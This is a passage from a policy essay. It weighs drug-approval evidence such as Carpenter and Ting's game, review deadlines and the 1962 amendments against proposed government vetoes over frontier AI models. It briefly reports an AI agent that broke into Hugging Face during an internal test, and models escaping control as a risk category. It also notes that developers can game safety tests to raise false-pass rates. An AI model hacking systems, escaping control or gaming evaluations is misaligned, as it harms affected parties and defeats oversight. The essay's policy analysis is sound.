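Adda and his co-authors linked trials of the same drug across phases and found that good early results made a company more likely to continue. This selective continuation explained almost all of the extra significant results in Phase III for large companies, but only about a third for small ones. Crude manipulation would produce a pile-up of barely significant results. They found no such pile-up in general, but the number of small companies' Phase III results did jump at the 5% threshold.

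The results for large companies fit the game well, since those companies seem to act on bad news before the regulator does. The unexplained two thirds for small companies may reflect manipulation, selective reporting or differences that the data did not capture. The study also lacks a comparison group of companies that faced no veto, so it cannot separate the FDA's effect from that of cautious buyers.

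Small companies may also have more reason to continue with a weak drug. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drug candidates. Young companies that had not yet developed a successful drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were worse and fewer of their drugs won approval. The difference was larger for young companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug. In the Carpenter-Ting game, a firm that withdraws loses only what it has already spent, but a manager with one product may also lose the company.

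### Testing the predicted errors

Carpenter and Ting's main test concerns Type I errors, or wrongful approvals. They couldn't observe these errors directly, so they used two substitutes. For drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of text that a GAO report devoted to significant changes in each drug's label after approval. Half of the 196 drugs had no such lines, and one had 48. For a later sample of 1,071 drugs, they checked whether each drug was on the market in other highly developed countries. About 6.1% had left the market in at least one of these countries, and 2.9% had never entered five or more of them.

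They did not test Type II errors in this way. The FDA eventually approves most drugs that succeed abroad, which leaves too few cases to analyze, and a good drug that every country refused would have no record of success.

In the game, cheaper testing leads to more bad approvals after short development and fewer after long development. Carpenter and Ting assumed that experienced firms test more cheaply, and measured experience by the number of compounds a firm had previously taken towards human trials. They grouped drugs by the firm's experience and by length of development, then estimated the effect of additional experience within each group, controlling for fixed differences between firms.

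In the table, a positive number means more experience went with more apparent errors. Standard errors are in brackets, and researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The columns use different scales, so only the signs are comparable across them. The foreign withdrawal figures come from Carpenter and Ting's probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

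| Group | Predicted sign | Label changes, divided at 72 months | Label changes, divided at 96 months | Foreign withdrawals, divided at 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced firms, short development | Positive | 0.173 (0.071), 18 drugs | 0.019 (0.032), 34 drugs | 0.371 (0.453), 45 drugs |
| Experienced firms, long development | Negative | −0.026 (0.014), 66 drugs | −0.059 (0.023), 50 drugs | −0.362 (0.179), 205 drugs |
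| Less experienced firms, short development | Zero | 0.085 (0.362), 19 drugs | 0.440 (0.287), 31 drugs | 0.497 (0.327), 78 drugs |
| Less experienced firms, long development | Zero | 0.036 (0.125), 93 drugs | −0.246 (0.149), 81 drugs | −0.041 (0.155), 360 drugs |

The prediction for long development has the most support. All three estimates are negative, and two are significant at the usual level. This prediction is also the more surprising of the two, so evidence for it counts for more. The prediction for short development is significant in only one column, which has 18 drugs, and the effect nearly disappears when the dividing line moves to 96 months. The null results for less experienced firms are weak support, because samples this small would detect only large effects.

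The size of the effects is also doubtful. Among experienced firms with long development, a typical increase in experience was associated with a fall of 9 percentage points in foreign withdrawals. Carpenter and Ting calculate that this equals 97% of the error rate in the sample, which is too large to take literally. When they analyzed all 1,071 drugs together, experience had no clear effect.

Carpenter and Ting also tested the prediction that a lower cost of applying reduces Type I errors. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency in return aims to meet targets for review times. The fees ranged from about $240,000 to $1 million, while the FDA estimated that an extra month of sales was worth $10 million on average, so they treated the Act as reducing the cost of applying. Faster approval was associated with fewer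 drugs that had stayed out of foreign markets, as the game predicts, but had no significant relationship with foreign withdrawals. The comparison depends on changes over time, and they acknowledge that better methods of detecting hazards might explain the association. A company may also have commercial reasons for not selling a drug abroad.

Label changes are a loose measure of wrongful approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, but only two left the market for safety reasons. Of the 33 drugs that went on to full approval, 26 had a safety action, compared with 6 of the 11 that left the market for any reason. Successful drugs may receive more warnings because more patients take them for longer.

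Whether a drug has been withdrawn also depends on how long it has been on the market. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injury, cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of a serious new warning or withdrawal over 25 years. Half of the new warnings come after the drug's first seven years. Recent drugs therefore look safer than they will prove to be, which could make approvals after 1992 appear better. Carpenter and Ting allowed for a steady time trend, but this probably removes only part of the problem.

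The most serious limit is that the sample contains only approved drugs. The game is about which firms apply, but the data leave out every firm that withdrew or that the FDA refused. Carpenter and Ting attribute experienced firms' lower error rate after long development to how the regulator adjusts its refusals. But experienced firms may instead be better at dropping weak drugs during development, as the findings of Adda and his co-authors suggest. The approved drugs would look the same under either explanation.

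### Approvals just before a deadline

Under the 1992 Act, the FDA agreed to decide 90% of standard drug applications within 12 months, shortened to 10 months after 1997, and 90% of priority applications within six months. If it missed these targets, it risked losing the fees that paid for its staff. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

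The deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Reviews before 1992 had no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 when the limit was 12 months and moved to month 10 when the limit was cut to 10, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

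It is less certain that deadlines also led to worse decisions. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having severe problems if the FDA gave it a "black box" warning, its most serious label warning, or if the drug left the market. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA could not reproduce the figures, and that a deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, said the vast majority of drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the study misclassified many drugs.

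Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Severe problems affected 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the other 226, a threefold difference, down from nearly fivefold before the correction. These percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the records can change the result considerably.

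The 2012 study used a larger sample and more controls. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the agency had too little time at the end of a review to settle the label and plan how to manage risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, was defending his own agency's decisions, though that does not make his analysis wrong.

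An alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. The FDA may approve easy cases early and still be working on hard ones near the deadline, so the later approvals would have more safety problems even without any rush. Evidence on holidays partly avoids this problem, because the calendar has little to do with how hard a drug is to judge. Cohen, Gurun and Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges have more serious adverse effects. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that about 20% of approvals come in the December surges, while an even spread would put about 8% in the whole month. This is still only a correlation, but it does not depend on the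 disputed deadline data.

These findings need not contradict Carpenter and Ting's result on the 1992 Act. A lower cost of applying could reduce errors overall while the deadlines increased them among drugs approved at the last moment.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The oldest dispute about screening concerns the 1962 amendments, which required proof that a drug works. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs in the United States fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to project how many there would have been without the law, and attributed the fall to the law.

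Screening would reduce the number of new drugs, but so would a barrier to good drugs. Suppose 40 of 100 planned drugs are good, and a law cuts the number that reach the market to 45. If the law drives away 50 bad drugs and 5 good ones, 78% of the remaining drugs are good. If it drives away good and bad drugs in equal proportion, 40% are good, as before. Since the number of new drugs is the same in both cases, the test for screening is whether their average quality rose.

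Peltzman tried to answer this by looking at demand. If many drugs before 1962 had been useless, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, and sales of new drugs should have held up better after the law. He found little difference and concluded that the market had already punished sellers of ineffective drugs. His test works only if doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, which the law's supporters doubted. A later FDA review of drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962 found nearly a third of about 3,400 products ineffective. This is strong evidence that there were many ineffective drugs to screen out, but not that the law screened out only those.

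Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Stricter regulation therefore probably caused a substantial part of the American decline, but part of it had other causes. The comparison does not show how many of the missing drugs would have been good.

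Estimates of the harm from delay are no more reliable. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control that opposes pre-approval of AI models, cites thousands of deaths a year from the late arrival of beta-blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. Carpenter and Ting trace one such estimate, of more than 10,000 deaths a year, to William Wardell. They note that he used no rigorous statistical method and that they know of no one who has replicated it. Delay surely cost some lives, but nobody has a reliable count to compare with the harm that the FDA prevented.

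### Whether approval favours the largest companies

Out of Control also argues that approval favors the largest companies because they can hire lawyers and compliance teams and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. It uses drug approval as an example but gives no figures on company size.

Research on drugs supports much of the objection. Carpenter cites Thomas (1990), who found that the 1962 law reduced innovation more at small firms than at large ones. He also cites Olson (1997), who studied drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 and found that reviews were shorter for firms with more employees, research spending and applications.

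The evidence is weaker on why large companies do better. They may have influence over the agency, but Carpenter's model of a regulator that learns about firms produces the same advantage without influence. He proposes that if the advantage of size shrinks once researchers account for a firm's previous applications, familiarity is a better explanation than influence. Olson interpreted her results as a sign that the agency uses size and research spending to judge quality. The findings on abandonment also suggest that large companies apply with better-screened drugs, which would justify some of the difference in treatment.

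The drug evidence also does not show that large companies receive easier decisions throughout. In Carpenter and Ting's data, greater company experience was associated with fewer apparent errors among drugs with long development times. If the regulator had simply favoured large companies, it would probably have approved more of their bad drugs whether development was short or long.

A small drug company can also sell or license a promising compound to a larger company, which pays for the late trials. This limits the harm to competition and the drug still reaches patients, but the larger company takes part of the profit and the industry becomes more concentrated. A small AI developer could sell its model in the same way, though an open-source developer that wants to give its model away would have nothing to sell.

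Whether the objection applies to AI depends largely on which developers the rule covers. Training a frontier model requires more money than most start-ups have, so a rule for only the most capable models would initially burden a few large companies. It could still protect those companies from new competitors, whose first reviews would probably be slower. If the rule also covered modified versions of existing models, it would affect many small developers at once, and the drug evidence on small firms would apply much more directly.

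## Whether any government holds a credible veto over frontier AI models

Drug companies drop weak products partly because the FDA has refused applications for decades. Frontier AI developers have no such record to judge by, so they must guess whether a government could and would block their next model.

A credible veto has five requirements. The law must let the regulator refuse approval. Releasing a model must be unlawful until the regulator approves it, so that the model stays off the market if nobody acts. The regulator needs staff who can judge the evidence in the time available. It must be willing to refuse despite consequences such as lawsuits, angry customers and ground lost to foreign rivals. It must also be able to detect unapproved releases.

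### What a gap in the veto costs

Suppose the regulator completes its review and enforces the result with probability q, and an unfit model passes the review with probability a. The model stays off the market only if the regulator follows through and the model fails, which has probability q(1 − a). It therefore reaches the market with probability

1 − q(1 − a).

With a false-pass rate of 1% and q at 95%, this is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0595, or about 6%. Most of that comes from the veto rather than the test. Cutting the false-pass rate to 0.1% would lower the figure only to 5.1%, while raising q to 99% would lower it to 2%.

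The effect on deterrence is larger. In the earlier illustration, where evaluations cost $10 million and release is worth $5 billion, the developer of an unfit model is deterred only if its chance of release is 0.2% or less. With q at 95%, even a perfect test leaves that chance at 5%, which is 25 times the threshold.

If the five parts fail independently, their probabilities multiply. If each part holds 99% of the time, q is about 95%. If each holds 95% of the time, q is 77%, and an unfit model gets out 23% of the time. Real failures probably overlap, since an agency that politicians do not support is also likely to be short of staff, and overlap makes q higher than these figures. But developers can also choose when to submit. If q averages 95% but drops to 60% when the agency has a backlog, a developer with a weak model has an incentive to submit it during the backlog, when it has a 41% chance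 of release.

### What the United States can do now

The main American instrument is *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

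The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, so it provides for testing but gives the government no veto. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray still consider it significant in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), because it is the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Three days before the deadline, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and even whether the scheme was truly voluntary remained unclear.

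On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped two models by other means. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to a company statement quoted in Simon Willison's *13th June 2026* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* explains.

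The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The model would now fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

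The episode is good evidence for some parts of a credible veto. The government was willing to interrupt a leading company's business, and the company obeyed the same day. Violations would have been easy to detect because customers reached both models through Anthropic. If the company had published the models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, no directive could have switched the copies off. But the models were already on sale when the government acted, and it had not announced a test that they could fail.

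### A review with a deadline

The American AI Security Act is the bill closest to approval regulation. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release it without approval.

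The 1938 drug law gave the FDA the same 60-day limit. Suppose that the NSA finishes 90% of its reviews on time, and that a finished review passes 1% of unfit models and 90% of sound ones. The table compares deemed approval with a rule that treats a missed deadline as a refusal.

| If the regulator misses its deadline | Chance that an unfit model is released | Chance that a sound model is released |
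|---|---|---|
| The model may be released | 10.9% | 91% |
| The model may not be released | 0.9% | 81% |

Deemed approval raises the chance of release by ten percentage points for both the sound model and the unfit one. This is a modest gain for the sound model, but it makes the unfit model's release twelve times as likely. It also gives a developer with an unfit model a reason to file late, file in bulk or answer questions slowly. A less damaging rule would pause the deadline while the regulator waits for information from the developer, and would let the developer go to court over a missed deadline instead of releasing the model.

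The number of releases makes missed review deadlines likely. OpenAI released seven GPT-6 models between early September and mid-November 2026. If each had counted as a new model or a substantial modification, 30-day reviews of this one developer's models would have kept almost three teams busy for the whole period.

### Whether the FRONTIER Act can halt a release

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). News reports differ on how much power it would give the government, but under section 8 of the House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents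 an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could therefore come before release and could cover internal use, which most other rules do not.

The ground for such an order is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. "Imminent" means the risk is present or impending. Release is lawful until Commerce makes its finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes reports, audits and emergency orders, but no step at which a developer needs permission.

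The same bill contains a test much closer to an approval threshold. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, the same comparison the regulator makes in the painkiller example. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. A finding of inadequate safeguards without an imminent catastrophic risk would not by itself stop the release.

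Suppose the stakes are so high that a regulator should refuse any model with more than a 1% chance of being bad. If Commerce could defend an "imminent" finding in court only when that chance was above, say, 20%, every model with a chance between 1% and 20% would go on sale against the regulator's judgement. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, makes a similar complaint that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require no actual harm.

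An emergency order would work as follows.

1. Commerce issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. It must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where Commerce must show adequate evidence. Commerce must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. Commerce may then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and Commerce can renew it on fresh findings.
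4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

Commerce could lose its chance to issue a final order by running out of time. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and Commerce can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and Commerce rules on day 40, Commerce has five days left to issue the final order. If it misses that deadline, it cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so it cannot issue a final order until something new happens. This is a kind of deemed approval after the event, and it would matter most when the evidence was hard to judge.

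In other respects the bill would make refusals more durable than the June directive did. An order would extend to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by relabelling the model. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June directive on that ground would be unenforceable, although an administration might cite another ground, such as espionage.

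### Powers that begin after an incident, or in court

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. This threshold is lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the harm or loss of control must already have happened. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* likewise describes the order as a response to a deployed model that causes catastrophic harm. Such an order cannot screen out a weak model before release, although the prospect of a shutdown may make the developer more careful.

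The bill's coverage also has gaps. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means a single model, a new model would be exempt at launch because it would have earned nothing yet. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Rep. Ted Lieu's office acknowledges in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* that the bill as written does not cover open-weight models.

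Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request, could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the ground would be an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds resemble the FRONTIER Act's, but under that act Commerce acts first and defends the order later. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also add another stage at which the government could fail, and so lower q. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a narrow power, since it would be subject to the rules it has drafted and had lost access to two of its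 own models weeks or months earlier.

### Europe and China

The European Union does not require companies to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, since the AI Act's conformity assessments apply only to high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to enforce separate duties on the providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

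The Commission often hears about a model early, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the test for systemic risk. But the developer can release the model unless the Commission acts, and the Commission has to build a case first. Its power also applies only in Europe. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the $5 billion prize, a developer refused there loses $1 billion but can still earn the other $4 billion.

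China's rule is the closest to approval regulation of any now in force. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample must be acceptable.

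Chinese developers can therefore expect the regulator to use its veto, and they can read the criteria. But the hazards listed in the standard concern content, such as political statements, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The list leaves out whether a model could help build a weapon or escape control. The measures also exempt research and in-house use. They make developers reveal what a chatbot will say, but very little about the risks that prompted the American bills.

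The table sets out who can stop a model under each instrument, and what happens if the government does nothing.

| Instrument | Status at 1 December 2026 | Who can stop a model | If the government does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Nobody | Release is lawful | Voluntary, with no power to refuse |
| Export controls | Used in June 2026 | US executive branch | Release is lawful | No published standard |
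| American AI Security Act | Bill | NSA, before release | Release is lawful after 30 or 60 days | Rewards delay by the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Commerce, at any stage | Release is lawful | Needs an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Homeland Security, after an incident | Release is lawful | Acts only after harm or loss of control |
| Anthropic's draft | Proposal | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Release is lawful | Needs an imminent threat and a court order |
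| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | Release is lawful | No approval before release |
| China's filing rule | In force since 2023 | Cyberspace Administration | Service stays off the market | Tests content more than dangerous capability |

### Staff, fines and the cost of refusing

A regulator with the power to refuse still needs people who can tell a weak model from a sound one. The American government's main AI testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a future administration could close it or change its purpose without new legislation. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have written the centre into law, with $100 million a year for three years. If evaluating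 one model cost $10 million, as in the earlier illustration, a year's budget would pay for ten evaluations.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong essay, lists the duties of a new Commerce office under the bill as introduced. The office would write rules for verifiers, license and oversee them, define a substantial modification, review incident reports, and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations cannot fill the gap in government capacity because they lack the staff and security clearances.

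If a rule forbids release until the regulator decides, an understaffed agency mainly delays good models. Under deemed approval, or any power that takes effect only when the government acts, such an agency lets bad models through. The American proposals all fall into the second group, so they depend heavily on staffing.

Refusing approval also causes the regulator political trouble. In the painkiller example, where a good drug is worth 1 to the regulator, the approval threshold was two thirds. If the political trouble from refusing is equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the threshold falls to half. If it is equivalent to a loss of 1, the threshold falls to a third, which is below the regulator's starting estimate of 40% that the drug is good. The regulator would then approve the drug untested, and the company would have no reason to pay for a trial.

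Refusal does more harm once people depend on a product. Stopping an unreleased model disappoints its developer and investors, but switching off a released one also cuts off every business that has built on it. Regulators using the emergency powers in the American bills would probably face this harder choice more often than a decision about an unreleased model. The June directive shows that one administration was willing to make the harder choice, at least for 18 days.

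Fines matter if a developer might defy the refusal. The illustrative model earns $5 billion over 20 months, or about $8 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty of $10 million a day would slightly exceed that, and the Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million would be more than double. Senator Josh Hawley's bill for mandatory testing by the Energy Department would set fines starting at $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), but it has not moved since he introduced it in September 2025. A model earning $20 billion over the same period would make about $33 million a day, more than either maximum. The FRONTIER Act also allows up to ten years in prison for wilful violations and lets a court order compliance without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Executives probably fear those sanctions more than the fines.

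### The case against an unwritten veto

The June directive was stronger than the bills in one respect, because the government could use it at once against any model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes pre-approval, considers this the directive's main fault. After Fable 5 returned, Cato argued that nobody outside the government knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Another private company had claimed that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, the government relied on verbal evidence, and Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks. Cato saw the result as a disguised licensing system, in some ways worse than a formal one, because an agency like the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds and give reasons.

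The deterrent in Tetenov's screening model fails if the firm does not know the test, because the firm then cannot estimate its chance of passing. An unknown standard also discourages firms from producing evidence. Suppose a release is worth $5 billion to a developer, and the developer could study one hazard for $100 million. If that hazard was the government's real concern, a good result would raise the chance of an undisturbed release by ten percentage points, so the study would be worth $500 million. But if the developer thinks there is only a one in ten chance that it has picked the right hazard, the study is worth $50 million, which is less than it costs. The developer does not run it, and may do better to spend time with officials.

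A government can also use a veto to punish firms for reasons other than weak products. In a later article, the Cato Institute reported that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, had said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". If refusal depends on cooperation, developers learn to cooperate, whatever the quality of their models. A developer with a sound model but a bad relationship with the White House might be more likely to be refused than one with a weak model and a good relationship. Cato adds that a company has no way to appeal, which is only slightly overstated. The main American export-control statute exempts decisions under it from ordinary judicial review, although a company can still bring constitutional claims.

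The government has a reasonable case for some discretion. If it published the capabilities that make a model a cyber threat, the list would help attackers choose which models to use. Capabilities also change faster than agencies can write rules, and the danger in June came from a report about one model's safeguards, which a rule written in advance might not have covered. A fixed threshold would tempt developers to stop just below it. Supporters could add that the directive had some effect, since Fable 5 came back with tighter limits. An unpleasant and uncertain default can lead a firm to tell the government everything it knows in the hope of satisfying regulators.

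These arguments are much stronger for keeping test questions secret than for keeping the standard secret. A government can keep its cyber exercises classified and still publish which hazards it tests for, who decides, how long the decision takes and how a developer can appeal. Under the June order, the benchmark and the threshold for coverage are both classified, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. A developer may therefore be unable to predict even whether its model will need a review. The disclosures that followed the directive also went mainly to officials in private, so other developers learned little about what to test.

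The objection is therefore strong against the June directive and weaker against a written emergency power. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce remove sensitive details from a published order, but Commerce would have to justify the removal, give the developer the information behind the order and state what would end the order. That developer would then know what evidence to produce. Other developers would learn something from the published version, but not the pass mark for a model that posed no imminent risk, because the bill does not set one.

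### The incoming Congress

The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November 2026, and it will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants it to pass before then. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

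None of the reported changes in Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would require approval before a model is released. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, and so would displace much of what California and New York have enacted. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes by 1 December.

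Other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal safety agency (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. But the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for something closer to the FRONTIER Act, a power to halt the deployment of models with catastrophic risks.

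Democrats cannot enact any of these alone. Their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, disclaims licensing and promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". An emergency power with Republican sponsors is therefore more likely to become law before 2029 than a requirement for approval before release. If Congress passes neither, the government can still use export controls, as it did in June, but developers will still have no published standard to meet.

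## What the regulator learns when tests can be hidden, chosen or gamed

Even a regulator able and willing to refuse a model needs tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones. Carpenter and Ting assume in their game that test results are open and unbiased, but a regulator of frontier AI cannot assume this.

### What makes a test informative

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models awaiting approval are unsafe, and that 95% of safe models pass the test. Then 760 safe models pass. If the false-pass rate is 5%, 10 unsafe models also pass, and the chance that a model with a pass is unsafe is

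10 / (760 + 10) = 1.3%.

If the false-pass rate is 60%, 120 unsafe models pass, and the chance is

120 / (760 + 120) = 13.6%.

The regulator started at 20%, so it has learned a little from the second test and a great deal from the first.

A pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by the pass rate of safe models divided by the pass rate of unsafe models. If the odds start at 4 to 1, passing the first test multiplies them by 95/5 = 19, to 76 to 1. Passing the second test instead multiplies the same starting odds by about 1.6, to 6.3 to 1. If safe and unsafe models pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and the regulator learns nothing from a pass, however much the test cost.

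The higher the stakes, the more accurate the test must be. In this example, a regulator that tolerates a 10% chance that an approved model is unsafe can accept a false-pass rate of up to 42%. One that tolerates only a 1% chance needs a rate below 3.8%, and even the first test doesn't meet that.

A regulator can estimate how often safe models pass by testing older models that have caused no trouble. The false-pass rate, which is the share of unsafe models that pass, is much harder to measure, and it is also the rate a firm gains from raising. If the regulator believes this rate is 5% when it is 60%, the regulator approves models it would otherwise have refused and can't detect the error from the test reports.

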